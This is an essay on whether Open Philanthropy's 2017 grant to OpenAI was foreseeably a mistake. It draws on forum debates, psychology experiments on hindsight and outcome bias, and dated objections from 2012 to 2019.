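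Buck thought Fowler could justify excluding people from future decisions only by showing that the grant was obviously bad in advance, and that these complaints fell well short of that. He pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, bettors considered it plausible that he would stay away. If Altman had stayed away, Fowler would hardly have called the foundation's influence underwhelming. Fowler said this moved him slightly, but that Open Philanthropy had been close to OpenAI and knew much more than the average bettor. Open Philanthropy may have known more in 2023, but that has little bearing on what anyone could have known in 2017.

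Buck's point is more convincing given how opinions of the grant had already changed. In July 2023, after OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research, one participant in the forum discussion wrote that the grant had paid off. In November, Will Aldred noted that OpenAI had promised only 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. At the growth rate he cited, 4.2-fold a year, the promised amount would be about 0.06% of OpenAI's computing power in 2027. During the crisis over Altman's dismissal, another participant saw a substantial chance of "a really major blunder" and some chance of one of the best decisions ever made. A third asked whether this referred to the grant or the dismissal.

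One participant in that discussion wrote that the grant still seemed like a good bet "as of 5:36pm PST, November 18, 2023". Before Altman returned, someone also wrote that they worried he might come back and remove the safety-focused directors. He did return, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. But judging the 2017 grant by the events of that week would be outcome bias.

Fowler's argument about the default outcome was better because it didn't depend on how the board crisis ended. He wrote that private companies rarely turn down huge profits or power. Others objected that OpenAI was a nonprofit when it received the grant. Fowler replied that the incentive to seek power remained, and that funders should be exceptionally cautious with any group whose stated goal is AGI, because the rewards for breaking its promises could be enormous.

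That is a sensible reason for caution, and someone could have given it in 2017. But "default" implies that the outcome was probable, and Fowler showed only that the danger was visible. Past cases would not have helped him much, since hardly any nonprofits were trying to build AGI, and charities rarely come to own something worth billions.

Some participants thought the mistake came later. One was surprised that the community had made so little effort to keep its influence on the board after Karnofsky left. He had stepped down because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to launch Anthropic. Another participant, Wei Dai, criticised how Karnofsky had used his connections. When asked in 2022 about OpenAI's agreements with departing staff, Karnofsky said he didn't know whether it used them and hadn't signed one. Wei Dai pointed out that he could have asked people inside OpenAI, and wrote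 that if the foundation had bought "a ticket to play the inside game", it had played terribly. Both criticisms could be right even if the grant was a good idea in 2017, and a more demanding funder might have got much more out of the same board seat.

### How to judge a decision afterwards

One participant in Fowler's thread argued that if OpenAI's behaviour really had been the default outcome, the best evidence would be that people had said so at the time. If everybody had disagreed, the participant added, it wasn't clear who should replace the people Fowler wanted to exclude. Fowler had first wanted "objective" outsiders to re-examine the decisions, but had already agreed under questioning that it would be better to choose people who had predicted the problem.

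Hoffman's public objection partly meets this test, though one objection is fairly weak evidence of how probable the harm was. The test can also miss opposition. As a newcomer, the same participant would probably have disliked giving money to OpenAI but wouldn't have said so with much conviction, assuming that respected people had subtle reasons they couldn't share. If many others felt the same, a bet could draw few objections even though many people disliked it.

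The participant had since concluded that everyone should voice opinions often, "so that later they can say that they've been saying this all along". The advice was at least half a joke, but anyone who followed it would make the test useless.

Someone else preferred to judge the leaders by how they had treated criticism. On this view, a leader who turns out to be wrong may deserve to keep the job if they said the decision was difficult and saw why others disagreed, but not if they ridiculed critics or used influence to keep critics' views from spreading. An advantage of this test is that people can apply it without knowing the result.

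By this standard, Open Philanthropy did reasonably well on openness and rather worse on racing, and nothing on its grant page resembles an attempt to silence critics. However, a leader can listen politely to every objection and still make bad decisions, so the test is a better guide to whether to trust someone's conduct than whether to trust their judgement.

Joe Collman argued that any system of punishment has a problem, because people notice failed bets but seldom notice good opportunities that were declined. If leaders lose influence only for visible failures, they will learn to make safe grants, and he thought Open Philanthropy was already too cautious. He made an exception for funders who support something that was clearly likely to do great harm. Fowler thought the grant fell under this exception and Buck didn't, which may well be the whole disagreement.

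Another participant, Ebenezer Dukakis, worried that a search for culprits would make evidence harder to get. The people who made the grant know the most about it, and they have less reason to describe their mistakes if doing so gets them excluded.

### Habryka's recollection

The strongest claim of foresight in the thread came from Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs LessWrong. He offered to defend a view close to Fowler's. He thought the strategy of seeking influence inside the laboratories had been really bad, had failed in predictable ways and had damaged trust in the community's leaders. Someone asked where the predictions were, if the failure had been predictable.

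Habryka answered that he had argued publicly against the strategy, "going all the way back to 2018". He said he had predicted that it would fail because of incentives, and that conflicts of interest would cause wider harm. He wrote that he could dig up the comments, but was confident that almost anyone he had dealt with at the laboratories would confirm his account. He didn't quote any of the comments in that reply.

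This is better evidence than a memory of private doubt, because public comments have dates and other people can look for them, but it is weaker than the comments themselves. A prediction that "it will fail because of incentives" would fit the decline of almost any company, so the credit he deserves depends on the original wording. Witnesses could probably confirm that he was opposed, but they might struggle to recall how likely he thought failure was or what he wanted people to do instead.

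A comment from 2018 came too late to affect the decision to make the grant, but it could still have influenced whether Karnofsky stayed on the board, whether people went to work at OpenAI, and whether donors backed Anthropic three years later. Habryka's recollection, if accurate, is therefore more relevant to the third bet than to the second.

A separate exchange shows why the wording matters. Habryka and another forum member disagreed about which way some of his predictions about Anthropic had been wrong. The other member remembered them as somewhat too paranoid. Habryka thought they had not been pessimistic enough, though most of the evidence wasn't in yet, and suggested that it might be a good time to make bets.

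His written criticism is easier to assess. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes his reasons for closing the Lightcone offices, a workspace for people in the field. One reason was that he was "quite worried" about Anthropic's plan for alignment. That text dates from after 2018, but readers can compare it with what Anthropic does next.

### What would have happened without the money

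Karnofsky has also defended the grant. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel asked him about grants that might do harm. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good and set important precedents, and that it was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He considered the grant a separate question, since much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

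A podcast listing, *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), dates the episode to 3 January 2023. The recording is probably older, because Karnofsky mentions Sam Bankman-Fried as one of several billionaires trying to do good and doesn't hint that his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed in November 2022. If so, Karnofsky was speaking before ChatGPT's release as well as before the board crisis, and he might not give the same defence now.

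Karnofsky also described his job as finding ten things to try and having nine "fail embarrassingly", in the hope that the tenth makes up for the rest. This reasoning can justify a grant that achieves nothing, but not one that does harm. Karnofsky acknowledged this, and said that the foundation tries hard to understand the downsides before it makes a large grant.

His comparison with a less careful company concerns whether OpenAI should exist. The grant raises a narrower question, because OpenAI already existed. The forum commenter who had reviewed the foundation's correspondence, and who thought OpenAI would certainly have started anyway, went further than Karnofsky on this question and hoped that the grant had slowed OpenAI down by delaying its search for investors. Altman's attitude had been roughly that he would love to have the foundation on board, but "no worries if not".

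A good deal of the disagreement comes from people comparing the grant with different alternatives:

| Who | What they compare the grant with | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | OpenAI without Open Philanthropy's name behind it | The foundation lent its reputation to a dangerous project |
| Fowler | The same $30 million spent on other safety work, and a poorer OpenAI | The foundation wasted the money and may have hastened AI |
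| Karnofsky | OpenAI's early decisions without his involvement | The influence was worth having |
| The commenter who saw the correspondence | OpenAI raising money from investors sooner | The grant did not speed OpenAI up |

The commenter's account weakens the charge that the foundation sped up AI, but it also helps the critics. If OpenAI would have created its for-profit arm even earlier without the grant, the commercial turn was more likely than it looked from outside, which supports Fowler's claim about the default outcome. If Altman could easily do without the money, Hoffman's suspicion that OpenAI valued the foundation's support for other reasons becomes more plausible. The commenter gave a more innocent explanation, that young organisations commonly give board seats to their largest backers and want to be on good terms with them.

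Another participant in that discussion thought the grant had probably made some difference, arguing that advanced AI research is a bit like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract big investors. With only $30 million, OpenAI would have a 1 − 0.99^30 chance of success, or 26%. If it already had $100 million, the grant would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it had $1 billion, success would be almost certain either way. The grant's effect therefore depends heavily on how much of the pledged money OpenAI could draw on, which Kelsey had asked about in 2017.

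The commenter, who had sat on the board of another AI research company, called this a bad analogy. In the commenter's experience, investors got excited about a good story and smaller successes along the way, so a laboratory didn't need one spectacular result before its money ran out. This criticism is fair and makes the grant's effect smaller and less certain, but it doesn't reduce it to zero.

Even people who agree about what would have happened without the grant can disagree about whether it was a good trade. Nobody had measured its effect on the speed of the race or on OpenAI's focus on alignment. One participant in the 2023 discussion imagined that it had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. Another replied that a speed-up of even 0.1% might do more harm than the 5% did good, but was so unsure that a decent argument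 could reverse this view.

Evidence about the benefits is just as thin. A forum user who searched for a published review of the grant's results found none, and took the lack of further grants as a sign that the foundation was disappointed. Someone else pointed out that OpenAI had investors after 2019 and needed donations less, which would also explain why there were no further grants.

### What private memories add

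More people probably had doubts in 2017 than the publications from that year suggest. People had several reasons to keep quiet. Newcomers deferred to those with more experience. A researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 wrote that people with inside knowledge and a bad impression of OpenAI felt constrained in what they could say and had conflicts of interest. A laboratory employee quoted in *Safety researchers should take public stance* expected public criticism either to go unnoticed or to irritate colleagues and reduce the employee's influence at work.

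Contracts kept some people quiet. Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that he was confident that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. He based this on private information that he couldn't share, so readers couldn't check the claim.

Confidentiality also hides favourable evidence. One forum user remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that she didn't regret the decision and that the board seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. This second-hand memory of an undisclosed benefit deserves about as much weight as an anonymous critic's memory of an undisclosed doubt.

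Recollections can still point towards better evidence. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* relies partly on what several former OpenAI employees said about its safety culture. Some, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke publicly, and others spoke privately. The public statements make the private ones more believable, but they all describe what OpenAI was like by the time these people left, so they are poor evidence of what a funder could have seen in March 2017.

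Memory is least reliable on the details that matter most for foreseeability, such as when people formed a view, how confident they were and what they expected. Karnofsky told Patel he thought the grant was from 2016, though Open Philanthropy published it in March 2017. He may have been thinking of the negotiations. The date matters because it determines whether a warning from January 2017 came before or after the decision. Hindsight bias can also distort people's memories of what they expected.

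In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, stated "for the record" a view about the danger of building superintelligence that he said he had held since 2010. He stressed that the view was personal and that the foundation had no single institutional one. If his memory is accurate, someone there was more worried than the foundation's careful public language suggested, but his recollection doesn't show what he or anybody else concluded about OpenAI in 2017.

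In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky dealt with this problem more carefully than most. He had often criticised the foundation's history in private and felt guilty that nobody had checked what he said. Before publishing his criticism, he set out what he believed the foundation and others had thought about AI over the years, and asked readers to prove him wrong.

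## Experiments on judging decisions after the result is known

Readers of Alexander or Hoffman today already know much about what became of OpenAI. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts judgement, usually by giving several groups the same account of a situation and telling only some of them how it ended.

### How likely an outcome seems afterwards

Baruch Fischhoff reported the three best-known experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. In the first, about 370 students in Israel read short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The four possible results were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group wasn't told the result.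 Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different result as the true one, so three of those groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the passage.

Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that result a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who didn't know. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. In every one, people who had been told a result rated it more likely than people who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

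In the second experiment, 80 students learned a result and had to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the result. Among the 94, those who knew the result guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Saying what Open Philanthropy should have realised in 2017 is much the same task.

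Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. The Gurkha passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 if they didn't know the result, 5.78 if they thought the British had won, and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

This finding matters most for old objections, because readers can change their minds about which parts of a dated essay count even though its text stays the same. In Hoffman's essay, the passage about two laboratories making each other hurry now stands out. It is easy to skip his remark that the laboratories probably weren't doing much that was relevant to superintelligence, but a reader in April 2017 might have taken that as his main point. Alexander's hope that the founders knew something he didn't is just as easy to overlook. A later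 reader can therefore quote an old text accurately and still find it more specific, confident and persuasive than its first readers did.

The effect was moderate, however. Fischhoff calculated that learning a result roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. Suppose a well-informed reader in early 2017 would have given OpenAI a 20% chance of taking outside investors within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. Doubling those odds gives 1 to 2, or 33%. Doubling the odds would turn a 5% chance into about 10%. Even the largest effect among Fischhoff's 24 comparisons, which multiplied the odds by 3.5, would turn 5% into 16%. If hindsight has a similar effect on judgments about OpenAI, it can't by itself explain why someone now thinks an outcome was 90% likely.

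The effect may not be the same size when people judge the AI safety community's bets. The students spent 20 or 30 minutes on obscure events that meant little to them, whereas people have argued about OpenAI for years, and some have friends or money involved. The effect also tended to be larger for results that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

The experiments also don't show how likely a British victory really was. Fischhoff pointed out that there is no clear way to assign a probability to a unique event, and that someone who had seen several similar wars could properly learn something from the result of another. He showed that students who knew a result overestimated how likely it had seemed to those who didn't. This tendency in the people judging can't establish that any particular failure, at OpenAI or elsewhere, was unforeseeable.

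### Attempts to repeat the result

Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success came from the larger study, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which closely repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.60. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means that about 73% of the people who know the result rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it.

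One of the failed replications is a Brazilian preprint, *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues (2025). They preregistered their plan, repeated the same experiment with 431 people, and found no significant difference between the groups. Pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12, which would put only about 55% of the informed people above the uninformed average. The reported uncertainty range, 0.07 to 0.37, isn't centred on 0.12, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. The other failure on the list has an almost identical summary and may report the same data.

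Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment in which people judged whether a scientific finding would hold up if repeated. FORRT reports 608 participants and an effect of 0.40. Together, these studies make it likely that hindsight bias is real, but its size seems to depend a lot on the people and the material, which is a reason not to apply a standard correction for hindsight to one's opinion of Hoffman.

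### Remembering one's own forecasts

A separate experiment, reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), tested people's memory of their own predictions. Just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates as accurately as they could.

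People remembered giving higher chances than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower chances to events they believed had not. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which uses the study to warn analysts about their own memories, reports that 84% of those who waited three to six months before recalling their forecasts showed the bias for events they thought had taken place. The original forecasts had also included many surprises, in which something happened that people had considered extremely unlikely, but people later remembered almost none of them.

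This is a good reason to prefer Habryka's comments from 2018 to his memory of them. Supporters of the bets can make the same mistake. Someone who was confident in 2017 that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit may now remember having expected the change and supported the grant anyway. A dated text removes this error, but a reader who knows the result can still read too much into it.

### Judging whether a decision was good

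People can also judge a decision unfairly when they know exactly what the odds were. In the first experiment in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher.

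Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have affected their ratings. Seven said it shouldn't have, but their ratings still showed the bias.

In medical cases, students might suspect that the doctor knew more than the description said, so another experiment used gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the outcome. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the safe choice more highly when they learned that the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

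People judge a decision partly by how the rejected option turned out. Nobody knows how the alternative to the 2017 grant would have turned out. When Fowler compared the grant with ten years of funding for an organisation like MIRI, each reader had to imagine what that organisation would have achieved. A reader who imagines a breakthrough in alignment will probably think worse of the grant than one who imagines ten years of papers that nobody used, though neither result would be evidence of how good the decision was in 2017.

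The finding about decisions has held up better than Fischhoff's. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered repeat of the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). Both effects are large, but they come from a single medical story. Every participant learned some result, so it is unclear how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

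In this larger sample, most people thought the result should count. Only 44 said that it probably or definitely shouldn't, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). This may help explain why arguments about the grant keep repeating. When Buck told Fowler in 2024 that a bad result didn't make the grant a bad decision, he relied on a principle that many people don't share.

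Baron and Hershey said that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the decider knew things that the judge doesn't. For example, suppose half of all funders investigate carefully, and 40% of their large bets fail, compared with 60% of the careless funders' large bets. If we know only that a funder's large bet failed, the chance that the funder was careless rises from 50% to 60%. In *Finding Error*, a paper on legal fact-finding, Sanchirico (2003) complained that people who apply the psychology of hindsight to the law often fail to separate the bias from this rational use of results.

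Open Philanthropy knew more about OpenAI than it published, so the outcome of its bet may be weak evidence of how well it investigated. The outcome should count for less as better evidence becomes available. For example, Zilis's message about Karnofsky's reaction to the for-profit plan is better evidence of how closely he was watching OpenAI than anything that happened to the company in 2023.

### Reasonable foreseeability and the flood case

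Courts face this problem in accident lawsuits. In negligence law, a defendant is generally liable only if a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen a risk of that kind of harm and taken more care. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that jurors are supposed to put themselves in the defendant's position at the time and judge whether the conduct was reasonable, regardless of the outcome. The harm need not have been probable. A $10,000 precaution that would prevent $100,000 of damage is worth taking whenever the chance of damage is above 10%. The same standard suits the argument about the 2017 grant.

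Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply this standard after an accident. One group considered evidence at an imaginary administrative hearing and decided whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Two other groups considered parallel evidence at an imaginary trial, after a flood had damaged riverside property, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Their instructions were to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood had been above 10%.

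The precaution was to pay someone to tend a bridge through the winter. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of participants wanted the city to hire bridge tenders when asked before any flood, and 56.9% said it should have hired them when asked afterwards. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 33 of every 57 people who faulted the city would also have decided against hiring them before the flood. The hearing before the flood and the trial after it weren't quite the same task, so the difference in setting may account for part of the gap.

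Professional training doesn't seem to prevent hindsight bias. A study that Palo Alto University summarises in *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found that judges who knew about a harm believed they would have foreseen it to a much greater extent than judges without that knowledge did. They were also more likely to find the defendant negligent, because the harm seemed more foreseeable to them.

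The flood case is the closest of these experiments to the dispute over OpenAI, because it concerns whether someone should have acted on a risk. Its results suggest that people who condemn the 2017 grant now but said nothing at the time may be influenced by hindsight. But nearly a quarter of the people at the hearing wanted the precaution, a bridge tender, before there had been any flood, so hindsight can't explain their view. Being in the minority doesn't show that they were wrong. Hindsight can't explain Hoffman's objection either, since he made it in 2017. The research gives no reason to think that he exaggerated the danger then, though it does suggest that his readers may now exaggerate how clear he made it.

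### Reducing the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't help much. Kamin and Rachlinski instructed one of their two trial groups to guard against it, and that group found against the city about as often as the other. Many people in the argument about OpenAI have had a similar warning from *Hindsight bias*, a post that circulates on LessWrong and describes the Gurkha experiment, but they shouldn't assume that it has protected them.

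One of Fischhoff's explanations for hindsight bias was that people might start from the known result and work backwards, which hides the points where events could have gone differently. If so, they should judge better after explaining in detail how events could have ended differently. Psychologists have generally found that this exercise reduces hindsight bias without removing it.

A reader could try this with OpenAI by imagining that language models stopped improving in 2018, so that OpenAI never needed billions of dollars, remained a nonprofit, and spent the next few years publishing useful but unremarkable research. DeepMind would have had little reason to hurry. People might then quote Hoffman's prediction that OpenAI would draw money and recruits away from groups working directly on alignment, and forget that he had mentioned a race. If, on the evidence available in 2017, this history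 seems about as believable as the real one, the race was less obvious than it now looks. If it seems far-fetched, the critics have a stronger case.

Outcome bias may need a different remedy. Aiyer and colleagues cite work from 2016 in which people judged decisions less by their results if they first considered what the deciders had intended. For the grant, this would mean stating what Open Philanthropy wanted from the board seat, and what it expected to go wrong, before discussing what happened to the board.

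### A blind test of the old objections

These remedies rely on people correcting themselves, which they do badly. It would be better to ask people who don't know the result. Fischhoff's first experiment provides a model for doing this with the objections to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The organisers would first collect dated texts about each bet from a fixed period, including favourable ones and objections that proved wrong. Using only the famous warnings would not show whether they stood out from the rest. The organisers would then remove all names and dates and shuffle the texts. Readers would say what each writer predicted, what would prove the writer wrong, and how confident the writer seemed. They would also estimate the chances of several possible futures and decide whether a funder should refuse the grant, attach conditions or go ahead.

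One group of readers would learn nothing about what happened. Other groups would read the same texts with either the true ending or a plausible false one attached. If the group without an ending picked out Hoffman's essay as unusually specific and convincing, hindsight would not explain his reputation. If only readers who had learned about the race picked it out, hindsight probably would explain it. The organisers should publish their scoring rules before they begin, so that they can't choose a flattering measure afterwards.

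A standard calculation gives the number of readers the test would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups. It would need about 44 per group if the effect is as large as the one Chen and colleagues found, and about 1,090 per group if the effect is as small as the Brazilian estimate.

Finding readers who don't know the result would be harder. Almost any educated adult has heard of ChatGPT, and changing OpenAI's name wouldn't hide what happened to AI in general. Even indirect knowledge may affect readers' judgments. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* follows up a 2023 experiment in which people's memories of their own estimates shifted after they learned the facts about other items in the same subject. The organisers could also disguise the technology, for instance by making OpenAI a biotechnology company, but Alexander's argument depends on AI's peculiarities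 and might not hold for another technology.

Readers would also need some background from 2017, and whoever selected it would know which facts had turned out to matter. One solution would be to give readers whole documents from the time, such as Open Philanthropy's grant page, instead of a summary written later.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on these objections. Without one, most judgements of how clear the warnings were will come from people who already know what happened.

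The test would be much easier to run on bets whose results nobody knows yet. Readers could now rate the objections to Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its pause pledge, with the names removed, and the organisers could seal the ratings for five years. Some of those objections will look prescient by then, and the ratings will show how readers judged them beforehand.

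## Objections from the same years that missed

Objections that proved wrong are harder to find than Alexander's or Hoffman's because hardly anyone has quoted them since, but many are still online with their dates. A fair way to collect them is to choose a few periods first, then take what critics wrote at the time, whether or not it proved right. Three periods suit these bets: May 2012, when Karnofsky criticised the best-known AI safety charity of the day; the last three weeks of December 2015, after OpenAI's launch; and early 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2.

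### Doubts that OpenAI would matter

Alexander feared that OpenAI's work would be far too useful to careless developers. Some other critics expected it to achieve very little.

An investor in AI start-ups made both objections in a blog post on 26 December 2015. Like Alexander, the investor compared open AI research to open nuclear technology, and feared a takeoff so fast that a lead of a few hours could become permanent. But the investor also argued that OpenAI would probably pursue the wrong technologies and so be irrelevant. Researchers were trying many routes to general intelligence, including probabilistic programming, reasoning by analogy, symbolic logic and chips modelled on neurons, and the investor didn't see how one laboratory could keep up with them all. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was fashionable, but researchers had laughed at one important branch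 of it for two decades, so the next breakthrough might also come from a neglected approach.

This argument was sensible, but its prediction was wrong. OpenAI stayed largely with deep learning, which its GPT models use, and it didn't need to keep up with every other approach as long as that one kept improving.

The investor also suspected that the founders weren't worried about AI taking over, and mainly wanted a stake in the next technology company worth tens of billions of dollars. That suspicion looks much better now. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, a podcast episode about OpenAI's plan to restructure its commercial arm, calls the company's future a "$300 billion question". The company's size doesn't prove the founders' motive, and their private emails suggest that they did fear what Google might do with AI. But the investor can look foolish or far-sighted depending on which paragraph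 a reader quotes.

The 798 comments under Alexander's essay are a less selective source, because people wrote them without expecting anyone to check later whether they were right. Reading the first four threads and the opening exchanges of the fifth avoids picking out the clever comments. Two of these five threads begin with remarks about deadly weapons and don't mention OpenAI's prospects.

In the third thread on Slate Star Codex, a reader called Basium welcomed Altman's plan to ask start-ups for data that OpenAI could use, but did not "necessarily expect" OpenAI to achieve more on its own than Ben Goertzel, a researcher who had long worked on general AI outside the big companies. This prediction was hedged, but it was wrong.

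The fourth thread was a defense of disclosure. A reader, Daniel, argued that if AI systems became harder to control as they became smarter, OpenAI could discover this in a system as smart as a rat and warn everyone. Alexander replied that the problem might not appear until AI reached human level. He wrote that the urge to have sex evolved because it led animals to reproduce, and that this worked well until one species became clever enough to invent contraceptives. Another reader, Dirdle, expected OpenAI to fix each fault in its weak systems and treat every fix as evidence that it could handle stronger ones. Dirdle's objection may be the best in the sample, but nobody can test it fully until much stronger systems exist.

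In the fifth thread, a reader called Nathan denied that being smart makes anyone powerful. He was objecting to the whole idea of AI risk, and so to Alexander at least as much as to OpenAI. That leaves only one claim in the sample about OpenAI's prospects that events have clearly tested, and it was wrong.

### Data, money and the nonprofit

OpenAI timed its launch to coincide with a conference chaired by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning. On 14 December he published an opinion article in The Guardian, *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015). He explained that in machine learning a programmer supplies a method of learning, which he compared to a recipe, and the system's behaviour comes from combining that method with data. He argued that Google and Facebook could safely publish their recipes because they kept the ingredients (vast quantities of data about their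 users) and the ovens (huge computing centres). Lawrence asked how OpenAI would get enough data to make progress. He also thought that building a way to share data might be much harder than sharing algorithms.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from about eight million web pages, a source Lawrence hadn't discussed, so its lack of private user data didn't stop it. Lawrence was more accurate about what outsiders could do with a recipe. When OpenAI described GPT-2 but withheld the dataset and the full model, other researchers had to rebuild them.

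In Futurism's *The Best Answers From the OpenAI AMA*, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba is asked whether OpenAI will create open datasets, and he says it will build a specific one if that would advance research. This is much less than the infrastructure Lawrence wanted. Later writers have remembered the early OpenAI as more generous with data. Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity* (2023) describes a company that launched with an open approach to data sharing and then became more closed, but Lawrence was already complaining in the first week that shared code and papers would not be enough.

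Other critics doubted that a nonprofit would make AI any safer. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told MIT Technology Review (2015) that things could still go wrong without a financial incentive. He also asked who would define the "good outcome for all" that OpenAI promised, since some of its backers had libertarian views that the public might not share. This is a good question, but no event could show that it was mistaken.

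James Allworth was more definite in Harvard Business Review (2015). He expected that if OpenAI shared its work with everyone, the main beneficiaries would be the big companies with the most computing power and private data, the same companies its founders seemed to fear. Big companies did gain a great deal. The Conversation's *The OpenAI saga demonstrates how big corporations dominate* describes their influence over AI as "overwhelming" after Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. But Microsoft got its position by investing in OpenAI rather than by exploiting free research. Google and Meta, which learned from GPT-3, fit Allworth's account better.

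The most accurate of these doubts, and one of the most obscure, appears in a post quoted by Siegel (2015) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nonprofits*. In it, the Digital Civil Society Lab saw "no reason to assume that the nonprofit structure is sufficient" for OpenAI's goals. Within four years OpenAI's leaders had reached a similar conclusion. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) attributed the creation of the for-profit arm to what they had learned about the limits of the nonprofit form. In the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence* later argued that Altman's return, secured by Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, suggested that the lab might have drifted far from its original commitments despite its unusual structure. The post was right about the weakness but didn't predict how the structure would fail.

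Readers argued about Allworth's article in *Is OpenAI Solving the Wrong Problem?*, a discussion that the user hype7 started on the technology site Slashdot. One said a cynic would argue that such rich founders didn't need outside investors because "the resource demands just aren't that high", at least for products with a broad market in the near term. OpenAI's leaders soon concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Another reader thought that the founders wanted power, would get it by giving everyone a free product, and could easily turn it into money later. That was fairly perceptive, given how many people use ChatGPT without paying, but people seem to have forgotten it along with the mistaken comments in the same discussion.

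### Karnofsky as a critic

Five years before he joined OpenAI's board, Karnofsky was himself a critic of this kind. In May 2012 he helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In a LessWrong post, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute and argued that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile on the Alignment Forum, his critique became the most-upvoted article LessWrong had ever had.

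The institute believed that a sufficiently powerful AI would reshape the world to suit its goals, so someone had to work out in advance how to give it "Friendly" ones. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built such an AI and 100 brilliant experts had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

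He also accused the institute of ignoring the difference between an agent and a tool. An agent works out the best action and takes it, while a tool only shows that action to a person, as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car. Karnofsky thought that tools would be much safer, and that people should expect advanced AI to work this way because nearly all software already did. He also saw a chance of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

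His remaining complaints were about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, it avoided measurable tests of its work, and its supporters believed, on little evidence, that they were unusually rational. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, largely accepted the criticism of its management. In the discussion under the critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he described improvements that had begun before Karnofsky wrote, some of them taken directly from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. Yudkowsky defended the theory, arguing that calling a system a tool made the mathematics of a safe design only a little easier, if at all.

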